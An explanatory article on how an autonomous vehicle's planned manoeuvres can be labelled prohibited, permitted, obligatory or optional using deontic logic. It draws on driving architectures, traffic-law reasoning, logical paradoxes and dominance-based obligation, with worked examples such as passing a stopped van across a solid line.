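# Classifying an autonomous vehicle's planned actions as prohibited, permitted or obligatory

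## What it means for a car to classify its planned actions

An autonomous vehicle uses software to sense its surroundings, decide where to go, and operate the steering, accelerator and brakes without a human driver. It must comply with traffic law, and some situations also raise ethical questions that no traffic rule settles. One proposal for dealing with both is to have the software label every available action before the vehicle acts. The labels come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They depend on norms, which are rules or principles that require, forbid or allow something. Roughly, an action is prohibited if the applicable norms forbid it, permitted if they do not, and obligatory if they require it.

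What receives the label is a candidate action: a manoeuvre or trajectory that the vehicle is considering and has not yet carried out.

### From sensor data to steering commands

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate modules, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a description of where the lanes run, which objects are nearby and where the car is. Prediction estimates how other road users will move over the next few seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a position and speed for each moment. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the vehicle.

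In the driving platform Autoware, for example, as described in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), the perception component models the surroundings, and the planning component uses that model to compute a series of waypoints toward the goal. The control component then computes a steering angle and an acceleration. The vehicle's position, heading and velocity go back to the controller at each step so it can correct small deviations, and to the perception component so the next plan starts from the car's actual position.

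A check on lawfulness fits most naturally between making a plan and executing it. In *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles*, Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017) separate perception, which describes the scene independently of the vehicle's goals and values, from planning, which assesses the scene in light of them. Detecting a solid line on the road is then a perception task, while determining whether the line rules out a manoeuvre is part of planning.

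*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning, which finds a path from start to destination; behaviour planning, which decides whether to follow, change lanes or yield; and trajectory planning, which calculates the short-term movement that carries out the chosen behaviour. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) uses the terms path, behaviour and motion planning for much the same steps. Candidate actions exist at all three levels, and different norms apply at each. A no-entry sign can exclude a route, and a ban on overtaking can exclude a manoeuvre. A program can check a minimum passing distance only against a trajectory, because only a trajectory contains the positions needed to calculate the distance. A label on the manoeuvre "pass that vehicle" is therefore provisional, because the manoeuvre covers trajectories that leave two metres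 of clearance as well as ones that leave twenty centimetres.

### A van, a solid line and four candidates

Suppose a car is travelling along a two-way street with one lane in each direction, a solid centre line and a pavement on either side. A delivery van is stopped in the car's lane with nobody at the wheel, and the lane is too narrow for the car to pass without leaving it. The planner, the software that generates candidate actions and selects one, compares four manoeuvres.

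| Candidate action | What the car would do | What the software has to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Stay behind the van until it moves off | How long the van will stand there |
| Cross the line now | Pass through the oncoming lane, which is empty as far as the sensors reach, and return | Whether anyone will enter that lane before the car has left it |
| Cross with a cyclist approaching | Follow the same path while a cyclist rides toward the car | Where car and cyclist will meet, and how much room the cyclist will have |
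| Mount the pavement | Pass the van on the other side, with two wheels on the pavement | Whether a pedestrian will step into the car's path |

The two crossings can follow exactly the same path over the ground but differ in what else is on the road. A label therefore applies to an action in a scene, not to a path alone, and the scene changes while the car waits.

### Value judgment in the 4D/RCS architecture

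Software that evaluates plans before executing them is older than the present generation of cars. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 2.0 of *4D/RCS*, a reference architecture for unmanned military vehicles that sets out which components their software should have and how those components should connect. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) prepared it for the Army Research Laboratory, combining NIST's Real-time Control System with an approach to machine vision from the Bundeswehr university in Munich.

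The architecture has four processes. Sensory processing detects, measures and classifies objects and events from sensor signals. World modelling maintains a representation of the surroundings and simulates what would happen if the vehicle followed a given plan. Value judgment computes how good or bad things are, including the simulated results. Behaviour generation makes and executes the plans.

Planning is a search. Behaviour generation proposes a tentative plan p, world modelling predicts its result r(p), and value judgment assigns that result a value V(r(p)). A plan selector compares this value with that of the best plan so far and keeps the plan with the higher value. The loop repeats until the planning period ends, and the executor then carries out the plan with the largest V(r(p)) among those tried.

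Value judgment weighs costs, risks and benefits, which differ by level of the hierarchy. At the lowest levels it may favour plans that minimise acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), in the middle those that save energy or time, and at the top those that reduce risk or exposure to the enemy. Albus and colleagues define an appropriate action as the one that maximises the probability of achieving the mission goals. The vehicle is also supposed to respect rules of engagement set by human commanders, and value judgment can set limits on risk, but the general mechanism for applying such rules is the cost function. In *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Albus (2002) reported very positive results but also that only the lower levels of the architecture had been fully implemented. Nobody had yet shown how well the approach would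 work for complicated rules.

### What a class adds to a score

A car could use a cost function to decide whether to wait for the van or cross the solid line. With invented numbers, the function might assign a penalty of one point for each second of waiting and 40 points for crossing. The car then waits if its software expects the van to stand for 30 seconds, and crosses if it expects 90. Raising the penalty for crossing to 1,000 points moves the threshold to nearly 17 minutes, but the car still crosses if it expects a longer delay.

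A score leaves out information that a deontic class supplies, although a large enough penalty may in practice keep the car from choosing a prohibited plan. Some plan always scores highest, even when the norms forbid every candidate, so the highest score doesn't show that a plan is lawful. A better score for waiting also doesn't show whether the car had to wait or could equally well have crossed. Classes don't rank permitted plans, so the planner still needs scores to choose between a quicker one and a smoother one.

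Obligation also differs logically from necessity. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) points out that engineers usually verify autonomous vehicles with temporal logics, formal languages for what holds always, eventually or within a time limit. These are logics of necessity, and in a standard logic of necessity, whatever is necessarily true is true. But what is obligatory isn't always done, because agents sometimes violate their obligations. A car that runs into the vehicle ahead was still obliged not to. An action's deontic class therefore doesn't depend on what the vehicle actually does, so it can be used to assess behaviour afterwards as well as to steer it beforehand. The "Deontic Machine", a formal model proposed in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019), is meant for both uses.

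Other designs do not use all the classes. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), one module searches for a reference path, a second optimises the vehicle's trajectory along it, and a supervisor evaluates the planned actions against ethical criteria and triggers replanning if they fail. Because the supervisor can reject a plan outright, its check is closer to a prohibition than to a penalty. But a pass-or-fail check does not distinguish a plan that is the only acceptable one from a plan that is one of many.

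### Judging an act that has not happened yet

Prakken's case study of Dutch law, *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, distinguishes an autonomous vehicle's task from that of courts and most legal reasoning software. The vehicle has to determine the legal status of its own individual actions in the immediate future, while driving, and often no human will be able to check or override the result. Most legal reasoning software instead helps people work out the status of something in the past, or of whole classes of future actions, as when they draft a contract.

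In some respects this makes the task easier. The car faces no opposing party, so it has less need of arguments. It also has less need to justify itself, since its main task is to behave acceptably, and a log file may be enough if a case does reach court. Most of the situations it meets are legally mundane. Prakken adds that the car has no evidential problems in the legal sense. It doesn't have to deal with witnesses or disputed testimony, but its facts are partly forecasts. It has to estimate where a cyclist will be some seconds from now, whereas a court can establish after a collision where the cyclist was. If the estimate is wrong, the label may be wrong too, even if the software applied the rule correctly.

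A car has little time to classify its planned actions. In the NIST architecture, a plan for the whole vehicle looks one minute ahead, with a new plan every 5 seconds, while a plan at the level that handles obstacle avoidance looks 5 seconds ahead, with a new one every 500 milliseconds. A component working at the faster rate would have at most half a second to label all the candidate actions before the next set arrived. The circumstances of an action can also change between cycles, for example if a cyclist approaches when the car is about to cross a line.

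Prakken also warns that the label does not by itself determine what the car does. People build autonomous vehicles to get from A to B, and obeying the law is one consideration among several. For example, slightly exceeding the speed limit in a queue of cars that are all doing the same is illegal but socially acceptable. He therefore calls the behaviour of such systems rule-guided rather than rule-governed. A rule-guided car still needs a specification of what the law requires.

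### Building compliance in, reasoning about the law, or training

Prakken distinguishes three ways of getting a vehicle to behave lawfully. One is regimentation, in which engineers design the system so that unwanted behaviour cannot occur. For example, a limiter stops a lorry from exceeding a set speed. For autonomous systems, the equivalent is to use automated verification before deployment to compare the system's behaviour with a model of correct behaviour, which the system itself never consults. This is difficult because nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet on an open road. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) describe a similar practice in software agents, where designers make prohibited actions unavailable, and they argue for agents that can reason about norms instead. The worry, suggested by their subtitle, *Justifying Compliance and Violation*,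 is that an agent cannot take a prohibited action in an emergency if its designers have removed it.

In the reasoning approach, the car carries an explicit representation of the law and derives the status of its actions from it. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) does this for rules from the UK Highway Code, written in a combination of logic and natural language meant for both people and machines. The program uses sensor readings to choose an action, and the surrounding simulation detects and logs violations. The project assumes that the sensor readings are correct, which is a large assumption in the van example, where much depends on recognising that the van is making a delivery and is not at the back of a queue.

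Training uses no explicit legal reasoning. The car learns to drive lawfully from many examples, and its makers test the result, but they can't guarantee that it will always obey the law. Prakken's example was a 2016 report from Google's self-driving project. The current form is end-to-end driving. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developers organise the learned parts of such a system around the final driving behaviour, and the output may be a plan or direct control commands. A separate component can still label a planned trajectory before the car follows it, but a steering command provides no plan to examine unless other software works out where the command would take the car.

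Training can also produce the labels. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a program learns from demonstrations which moves are permitted at a stop line. The norm it has to recover allows a car to wait at any time, but to enter the crosswalk only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is present and no pedestrian is within 3 metres. Training treats every demonstrated move as permitted and every other move in the same situations as not permitted. The labels therefore depend on the quality of the demonstrations. If drivers in the recordings habitually crossed solid lines to pass vans, a program trained this way would label the manoeuvre permitted, regardless of the law.

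For that reason, neither training nor, on Prakken's account, regimentation removes the need to state the law precisely. Engineers have to compare the car's designed or learned behaviour with what the law requires. They cannot do this one rule at a time, because an action's status often depends on which of several rules takes priority. Whichever approach a manufacturer chooses, either the car's software or engineers during testing must work out the correct label for each of the four candidate actions behind the van.

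## Prohibited, permitted, obligatory and optional

Labelling the four manoeuvres behind the van requires exact definitions, and one operator is enough to give them. Let O(p) mean "it is obligatory that p", where p is a statement such as "the car crosses the line", and let ¬p mean "not p". The classes then follow:

- p is prohibited if O(¬p): not doing it is obligatory.
- p is permitted, or P(p) for short, if ¬O(¬p): not doing it is not obligatory.
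- p is optional if ¬O(p) and ¬O(¬p): neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), versions of this scheme go back to William of Ockham and appear quite explicitly in Leibniz.

### Acceptable worlds

Standard deontic logic, the most cited and studied system in the field, combines these definitions with ordinary propositional logic, one extra rule and two axioms. The rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory, which is mainly a technical convenience. Under axiom K, if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q). For example, if a car must pull over, and it must indicate if it pulls over, then it must indicate. Under axiom D, O(p) implies ¬O(¬p), so obligations never conflict. For example, a car cannot have both a duty to stop and a duty not to stop.

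Logicians interpret the system with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. Each world has a set of one or more acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory in the original world happens. An action is obligatory if it happens in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, prohibited if it happens in none, and optional if it happens in some but not all. Axiom D holds because there is always at least one acceptable world. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would be true in that world, which is impossible.

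To apply this to the van, we assume three rules without exceptions: never cross a solid line, never enter the oncoming lane while someone is approaching in it, and never drive on the pavement. We also assume that the four candidates are the car's only options.

| Candidate action | Solid centre line | Broken centre line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Obligatory | Optional if the oncoming lane is empty, obligatory if a cyclist is approaching |
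| Cross the line now | Prohibited | Optional |
| Cross with a cyclist approaching | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Mount the pavement | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Waiting is obligatory at the solid line, even though none of the three rules mentions it, because the car waits in every world where it breaks no rule.

The labels also depend on which norms the software applies. Prakken uses almost the same manoeuvre, passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nobody is approaching, as an example of illegal but socially acceptable driving. "Cross the line now" is prohibited by law but permitted by convention, so a label is incomplete unless it specifies the norms behind it.

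If we add a fourth rule against stopping in the lane, the rules exclude all four candidates when the line is solid. No acceptable world remains, so standard deontic logic cannot describe the situation. If a programmer enters the conflicting obligations anyway, everything becomes obligatory, including driving on the pavement. Logics that tolerate conflicting norms drop one of the principles that lead to this result.

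### Overlapping labels

If p is obligatory, axiom D implies that ¬p is not obligatory, so p is permitted. The labels "obligatory" and "permitted" therefore overlap. A component that had to return exactly one of "prohibited", "permitted" and "obligatory" would have two correct answers for waiting at the solid line. Obligatory, optional and prohibited actions form a partition, and the permitted actions are those that are either obligatory or optional.

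A program can place any action in this partition by checking whether the norms prohibit doing it and whether they prohibit not doing it.

| | Norms prohibit not doing it | Norms do not prohibit not doing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Norms prohibit doing it** | Conflict, which axiom D rules out | Prohibited |
| **Norms do not prohibit doing it** | Obligatory | Optional |

An action can be optional and still matter, so "optional" differs from "indifferent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a faculty meeting that someone may skip although it matters whether they attend. Letting another driver out of a side street is also optional but not indifferent where no rule requires it. "You can drive on, but you ought to let her in" is sensible advice, but it becomes a contradiction if O stands for "ought" and P for "can", because P(¬p) means ¬O(p), where p is letting her in.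 In a system for classifying actions, O therefore has to mean "must". Milder recommendations have to be represented another way, for example in the scores that a planner gives to permitted plans.

### Why "always" cannot express obligation

Engineers who verify vehicles with temporal logic use an operator, □, to mean "at every future moment". The formula □(in lane) does not express the obligation "the car must stay in its lane" because, unlike necessities, obligations can be violated. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the example of a stop sign. Expressed as a necessity, the norm becomes "in all accessible worlds, the car stops", which excludes the possibility that its brakes fail and it doesn't stop.

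The temporal formula still works as a test of behaviour, but treating it as the obligation itself causes problems. □(in lane) is true of a drive exactly when the car stays in its lane throughout. If the car leaves its lane, the formula is false, so the car would have had no obligation to stay there and would have violated nothing. Asserting the formula together with the departure produces a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. The software then cannot work out contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because the car has violated another obligation.

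A standard logic of necessity counts the actual world among the accessible possible worlds, but in deontic logic the actual world need not be acceptable. Logicians can add the principle O(O(p) → p), meaning that obligations ought to be met, though this does not imply that anyone meets them.

Obligation also differs from prediction and ability. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* distinguishes four statements: the car will eventually change lanes, the car sees to it that it changes lanes, the car can change lanes, and the car ought to change lanes. No two are automatically equivalent. A car that skids on a slippery patch may end up in the next lane without having done anything to bring that about, and the skid does not determine whether the car ought to be there.

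Engineers can keep their temporal formulas by placing them inside the obligation operator. O(□(in lane)) means that the car stays in its lane throughout every acceptable world, and it remains true even if the car drifts out. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found another solution, which defines obligation using necessity and one extra constant. Let d mean "all normative demands are met", and let □ now stand for necessity in general. Then O(p) is short for □(d → p), which means that, necessarily, if all demands are met, p is the case. A violation makes d false and leaves the conditional true. The definition also requires that it be possible to meet all the demands, which again excludes conflicts.

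### Explicit permission and the absence of a prohibition

P(p) means only that the norms do not prohibit p, but a norm can also explicitly permit an action. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, use the usual terms "weak permission" for the mere absence of a prohibition and "strong permission" for an explicit permission, which requires at least one norm that permits the action. On their account, an explicit permission takes effect only if no prohibiting norm prevails over it, so an explicitly permitted action is also not prohibited. An action that is not prohibited, however, need not be explicitly permitted.

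Dutch traffic law contains explicit permissions that make exceptions to obligations. Prakken gives the example of the rule that drivers must keep to the right as much as possible, which is followed by a provision that cyclists may ride in pairs. Without this provision, the cyclist on the outside would arguably be breaking the general rule.

Prakken argues that a speed limit only prohibits driving faster than the limit, although it looks like an explicit permission to drive at any speed up to it. This distinction mattered in California, where police stopped a Google self-driving car that had caused a long queue by driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on such roads for safety reasons, but the police considered it in breach of a rule against driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic. Prakken adds that in the Netherlands the car would have violated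 Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids causing danger on the road or impeding traffic.

If the speed limit permitted every lower speed, that permission would conflict at 24 mph with the rule against impeding traffic, and the software would need to know which has priority. Under Governatori and Rotolo's cautious approach, neither "permitted" nor "prohibited" follows until somebody establishes which norm is stronger, so the car would have no label for driving at 24 mph. On Prakken's reading there is no conflict. The car obeyed the speed limit but broke the rule against impeding traffic, so the label is "prohibited".

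The distinction also matters when no rule covers a case. Suppose a small delivery robot rolls toward the road in front of the car, and the rules on giving way mention vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but not robots. If no other rule applies, driving on is permitted in standard deontic logic, although no norm explicitly permits it. In this logic, every statement is obligatory, optional or prohibited, so there is no fourth class for cases that lawmakers have not considered. One remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add an operator that means "according to this normative system". With it, a program can record that the traffic code does not make driving on obligatory, optional or prohibited.

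Dutch law leaves less room for such gaps. According to Prakken, Article 5 is a fallback for dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids. The car may not drive on if that could cause danger, whether or not the rules on giving way cover robots. If they don't, a program that checked only the specific rules would wrongly classify driving on as permitted.

Programmers must choose a default for actions that the encoded norms do not cover. Requiring explicit permission would prevent the car from doing most ordinary things, since traffic law mostly states obligations. Treating everything not prohibited as permitted is more practical and fits the usual definition, but it turns every rule the programmers forgot to encode into a permission.

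### Ross's paradox at a red light

Under the inheritance rule of standard deontic logic, anything that follows logically from an obligatory statement is itself obligatory. "The car stops at the red light" implies "the car stops at the red light or mounts the pavement", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. So if the car must stop, it must stop or mount the pavement, and oddly, it can fulfil this second obligation by mounting the pavement. Alf Ross raised the problem in 1941 with the example of a letter that somebody is obliged to post, and therefore obliged to post or burn.

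It does not follow in this logic that the car may mount the pavement. Doing so could be prohibited without contradicting anything in the example, and a car that drives through the light still violates the original obligation to stop. Some logicians therefore defend the inheritance rule. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda explained it by the way people talk. In his account, nobody who knows that the letter must be posted would say only that it must be posted or burned, so the weaker sentence sounds misleading even if it is true.

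Other logicians reject the inheritance rule. This blocks the paradox, but the rule also supports inferences that a car needs. For example, if the car must stop and keep the junction clear, it should follow that the car must keep the junction clear. A logic without the rule has to derive such conclusions in another way. In *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, Hansen argues against a proposal of this type by Sven Danielsson and maintains that restricting the rule does not solve the paradox.

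For a car, the defence of the rule seems adequate as long as the software checks each plan against the original norms. The derived obligation does harm only if a component treats it as a separate instruction, or counts it as a fulfilled duty when measuring how well the car behaved.

### "You may turn left or right"

Permissions with "or" are harder to formalize. A driver who reads "you may turn left or right" understands that both turns are available. Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic, made the same observation about "you may work or relax". Under the principle of free-choice permission, P(p or q) implies both P(p) and P(q). Standard deontic logic does not include this principle. It requires only one acceptable world in which the car makes one of the turns, so P(left or right) can be true when turning right is prohibited.

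Simply adding the principle is disastrous, as a short derivation shows:

1. "The car turns left" implies "the car turns left or mounts the pavement".
2. If the car may turn left, it may therefore turn left or mount the pavement, by the inheritance rule for permissions.
3. By free choice, the car may mount the pavement.

The same steps work for any other action. One permission would make everything permitted, and nothing could be prohibited or obligatory.

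One group of replies keeps the logic unchanged and treats free choice as an inference listeners draw from a speaker's choice of words. Another builds it into the meaning of "may" or "or". *Expressing permission* discusses evidence on this dispute from ordinary English. People can cancel the inference by adding "but I won't tell you which", although theorists disagree about whether this exposes an ambiguity or removes a premise of the inference. Negation is more revealing. "You may not turn left or right" prohibits both turns. If "you may turn left or right" simply meant "you may turn left and you may turn right", denying it would mean only that at least one turn is prohibited. A theory that builds free choice into the meaning of the sentence therefore has to explain the negative case separately. *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015) proposes a semantic solution that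 also covers Ross's paradox. It revises the meaning of "or" and starts from cases in which what an agent ought to do depends on what she actually does.

Governatori and Rotolo restrict the free choice principle instead. They point to a rule of etiquette that allows dinner guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Under unrestricted free choice, talking would be both permitted and prohibited for anyone who has started to eat. Their version applies to explicit permissions. Suppose arrows painted on a lane permit turning left or right. If a temporary sign prohibits the right turn, only the left turn is explicitly permitted. If neither turn is prohibited, each is explicitly permitted. They also drop the inheritance rule for explicit permissions, which removes step 2 from the derivation and so prevents the explosion.

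A planner that only needs to check whether a turn is prohibited can avoid the puzzle, because both turns are permitted if no norm prohibits either. Free choice matters when something else depends on an explicit permission. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, an online shop lets customers exchange a badly fitting item or keep it and take a refund, and customers who use their permission to exchange must return the original packaging. Without some form of free choice, the logic cannot derive the permission to exchange, so it cannot derive the duty to return the packaging either. In traffic, a program may need to determine which manoeuvre an exception covers. The simplest precaution is for programmers to encode the arrows as two permissions, one for each turn.

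The planner needs a label for the combined action because two actions can each be permitted when the combination is not. A car may be free to park in either of two bays but not across both. Likewise, accelerating and changing lanes can each be permitted when doing both at once would leave too little room for the car behind.

### Kinds of action and individual trajectories

Norms nearly always apply to kinds of action, such as turning left or crossing a solid line, whereas the planner works with individual trajectories. A left turn can be slow or fast, wide or tight, and made before or after a pedestrian has crossed, so "turn left" covers many trajectories. Each trajectory also belongs to several kinds at once. It may cross a line, pass a van, stay below the speed limit and leave a cyclist 80 centimetres of room.

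Some deontic logics apply their operators to actions rather than statements, and they define permission for a kind of action in two ways. On the weaker definition, a kind of action is permitted if at least one way of carrying it out is acceptable. On the stronger one, every way of carrying it out must lead to an acceptable result. The stronger definition allows free choice without making every action permitted. If every left or right turn is acceptable, then every left turn is too, but it doesn't follow that driving on the pavement is acceptable. However, hardly any manoeuvre is permitted on the stronger definition, because almost every manoeuvre can be done recklessly. For a planner, "you may turn left" can therefore mean only that some left turns are acceptable, and each trajectory still needs its own check.

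If a kind of action is prohibited and no exception applies, every trajectory of that kind is prohibited. For example, when the car must not cross a solid line, it must not follow any trajectory that crosses it, however slow or smooth. But when a kind of action is obligatory, the car can usually choose among several trajectories that comply. If it must wait behind a van, it can brake earlier or later and stop two or three metres away.

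Suppose the planner generates 200 trajectories at the solid line, of which 60 stay behind the van, 100 cross the line and 40 use the pavement. The rules prohibit the 140 that cross the line or use the pavement. All 60 permitted trajectories stay behind the van, so staying behind it is obligatory, while each of the 60 is optional. This fits Kanger's definition, because meeting all the demands requires staying behind the van. A single trajectory would be obligatory only if it were the only one permitted. Dominance-based definitions of obligation have a similar form, but are based on what the best available actions have in common.

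This method works only if the set of candidates is large and varied enough. If the planner generated only one waiting trajectory, the software would label it obligatory, even though the car could lawfully stop half a metre sooner. Similarly, if the planner's settings prevent it from generating a stop closer than two metres, all 60 trajectories will keep that distance, and the software would report a duty to keep it even though no norm requires it. To avoid such errors, the value-judgment component has to determine what the norms require of every trajectory the car could drive, including those the planner did not generate.

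## Obligation as what the best available actions have in common

Standard deontic logic starts from a set of acceptable worlds but does not specify where that set comes from. In the example of the 200 trajectories, it came from three traffic rules. Dominance Act Utilitarianism instead assigns a value to every way the future could go. These values determine which actions are best, and an agent's obligations are what its best actions have in common. The philosopher John Horty developed this logic in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied it to self-driving cars in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). Many control systems already maximise some numerical utility, and engineers can use this logic to work out which obligations that utility implies.

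### Histories, choices and dominance

This logic models time as a tree. Each point is a moment, and a history is one complete branch from the root into the indefinite future. An action at a given moment is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent takes it. If the car behind the van waits, it rules out every history in which it crosses the line at that moment, but histories in which the van leaves after ten seconds remain possible, as do those in which the van leaves after ten minutes.

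An agent "sees to it" that A if A is true in every history its action leaves open. A stricter operator, "deliberately sees to it", also requires that A was avoidable, meaning that A is false in at least one history that was possible at that moment.

Each history h has a numerical value, Value(h). The outcome of an action also depends on what other road users do at the same time, and each combination of their choices is a state. Action K′ is at least as good as action K if, in every state, every history K′ leaves open has at least as high a value as every history K leaves open. K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K and K is not at least as good as K′. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and an agent with finitely many actions has at least one optimal action.

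The deontic classes follow from the optimal actions:

- The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.
- A is prohibited if every optimal action guarantees that A is false.
- A is permitted if at least one optimal action leaves open a history in which A is true.

This is a weak kind of permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas paraphrase it as being able to ensure A without violating an obligation, but the formula requires only that A remain possible.

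### Waiting, passing and reversing

Suppose the car behind the van can wait, pass or reverse. This example leaves out the traffic rules. In one state the oncoming lane is clear, and in the other a cyclist is riding along it, hidden from the car by the van. States are other agents' choices, so the cyclist's presence counts as the cyclist's choice. The values are invented.

| Action | Lane clear | Cyclist hidden |
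| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Pass | 8 | 0 |
| Reverse | 2 | 2 |

Waiting dominates reversing because it has a value of 5 in both states, while reversing has a value of 2. Neither waiting nor passing dominates the other, because passing is better if the lane is clear and waiting is better if the cyclist is there. Waiting and passing are therefore both optimal. All they have in common is that the car does not reverse, so "do not reverse" is obligatory, while waiting and passing are optional.

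Now suppose passing scores 4 and 0. Waiting is then better than passing in both states and dominates both alternatives, so it is obligatory and passing is prohibited. The outcome for the cyclist is as bad as before, but the car now has a duty to wait because passing scores lower when the lane is clear. Most people would expect such a duty to depend on the danger to the cyclist.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* works through a similar case, in which a car can stay behind a slower one or pass it through the oncoming lane. Staying removes the risk of a head-on collision. Every history in which the car stays therefore has a higher value than every history in which it passes, so the car ought not to pass. If it pulls out anyway, the histories in which it returns have higher values at the next moment, so it ought to change back within two time steps, and this second obligation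 does not have to be written as a separate rule.

The same mechanism also produces unintended obligations. If every history in which the car stays in its lane also keeps the motor's energy consumption below some level, the car ought to keep it below that level, even if the values were assigned without regard to energy. The paper accepts this because low consumption is a necessary condition of an optimal history. A component that reports obligations to a planner would have to separate these by-products from the obligations that matter.

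### Checking a controller against its obligations

To find out whether a controller has a given obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model it as an automaton, a finite set of states connected by actions, with a weight on each transition. A further function turns the weights along a path into the value of a history. For example, if each weight is a time to collision and the function takes the minimum, the value of a history is the closest the car ever comes to a collision. The algorithm has four steps:

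1. For each action available now, construct a version of the automaton that must begin with that action.
2. Compute the lowest and highest values that its histories can have.
3. Discard the action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
4. Use an ordinary model checker, a program that tests a formula against every path through a model, to see whether each remaining action guarantees A.

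If all the remaining actions pass, the controller has the obligation. It may not meet that obligation, but a controller that always takes an optimal action will.

Step 3 compares ranges of values, whereas Horty's definition compares actions state by state. The two tests can give different answers once a model treats other road users' choices as separate states. Suppose waiting scores 9 and 5 in two states, and passing scores 6 and 0. Waiting is better in each state, so it is obligatory under Horty's definition. But the ranges, 5 to 9 and 0 to 6, overlap, so the algorithm would count both actions as optimal and would not classify waiting as obligatory. This type of error can hide an obligation but cannot create one, because range dominance implies dominance in every state.

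The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Conditional obligations, which apply only if some condition holds over a limited number of steps, add a factor that grows exponentially with that number. With three transitions out of each state and a condition spanning ten steps, the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the method in Python with an existing model checker, nuXmv, but they report no run times. They designed it for engineers to use when examining a controller before deployment, and they give no evidence that it could label candidates within a half-second planning cycle.

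Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's test case was a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Its designer had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. Surprisingly, the model checker found that the controller has an obligation never to collide only in a state where the car has abandoned the manoeuvre. A car without the controller can always drive recklessly into this one, so no action provides the guarantee of safety that an obligation requires. The obligation is absent even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because the car still doesn't prevent collisions by itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore see avoiding collisions as a task for the group of cars. That may be logically right, but a driver still has a duty of care when others might be reckless.

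They then changed the model so that a collision required both cars to behave badly, and finally changed only the weights. The table gives the results for a state in which the car can yield or refuse to yield.

| Obligation or permission | Original model | Modified model | Modified model, new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May refrain from insisting on waiting for right of way | Yes, but trivially | No | Yes |
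| May deliberately proceed without right of way | No | No | Yes |

In the modified model, yielding is obligatory because a high weight makes it the only optimal action. Once the new weights make not yielding optimal as well, yielding is no longer obligatory and driving aggressively is permitted. Defensive weights also have drawbacks. In the original model, an ambulance may leave the highway within four steps, but weights that favour courteous cruising can remove that permission in the modified model.

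### What the analysis of RSS found

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposal by Mobileye, a division of Intel, for rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. Besides formulas for safe distances, it has six rules in ordinary language:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
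5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. You do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of the rules and left out the fourth and fifth as too vague. The fourth would apply when a cyclist is hidden behind a van.

Even the first rule has two readings. If it means that the car ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind, the obligation no longer holds once a collision is unavoidable. The rule could also mean that the car ought not to *deliberately* see to such a collision, in which case the obligation still holds and the car trivially satisfies it. This second reading also avoids the problem with the highway controller, since a car can refrain from causing a collision even if it can't guarantee that none will happen.

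The third rule was harder to formulate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first defined taking the right of way as proceeding without everybody else giving way. Not taking it then means that the car does not proceed or everybody else gives way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, only the second half can be true, so the car ought to make everybody else give way, which is unreasonable. They therefore replaced the rule with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". But this is logically equivalent to "the car has been granted right of way or does not proceed", so by the same argument the sliding car ought to see to it that it is granted right of way. Prohibiting only *deliberately* taking the right of way would avoid this consequence, but the rule would be weaker. They also added a duty on the whole group of cars to give somebody the right of way,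 because traffic would otherwise stop.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis* treats the sixth rule as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap, and comments that a car must sometimes force its way. *Algorithmic Ethics* changes it to a permission, so a car may drive assertively but may also wait. This required changing the wording from "should not wait" to "do not have to wait". The two versions would produce different behaviour next to a slow queue.

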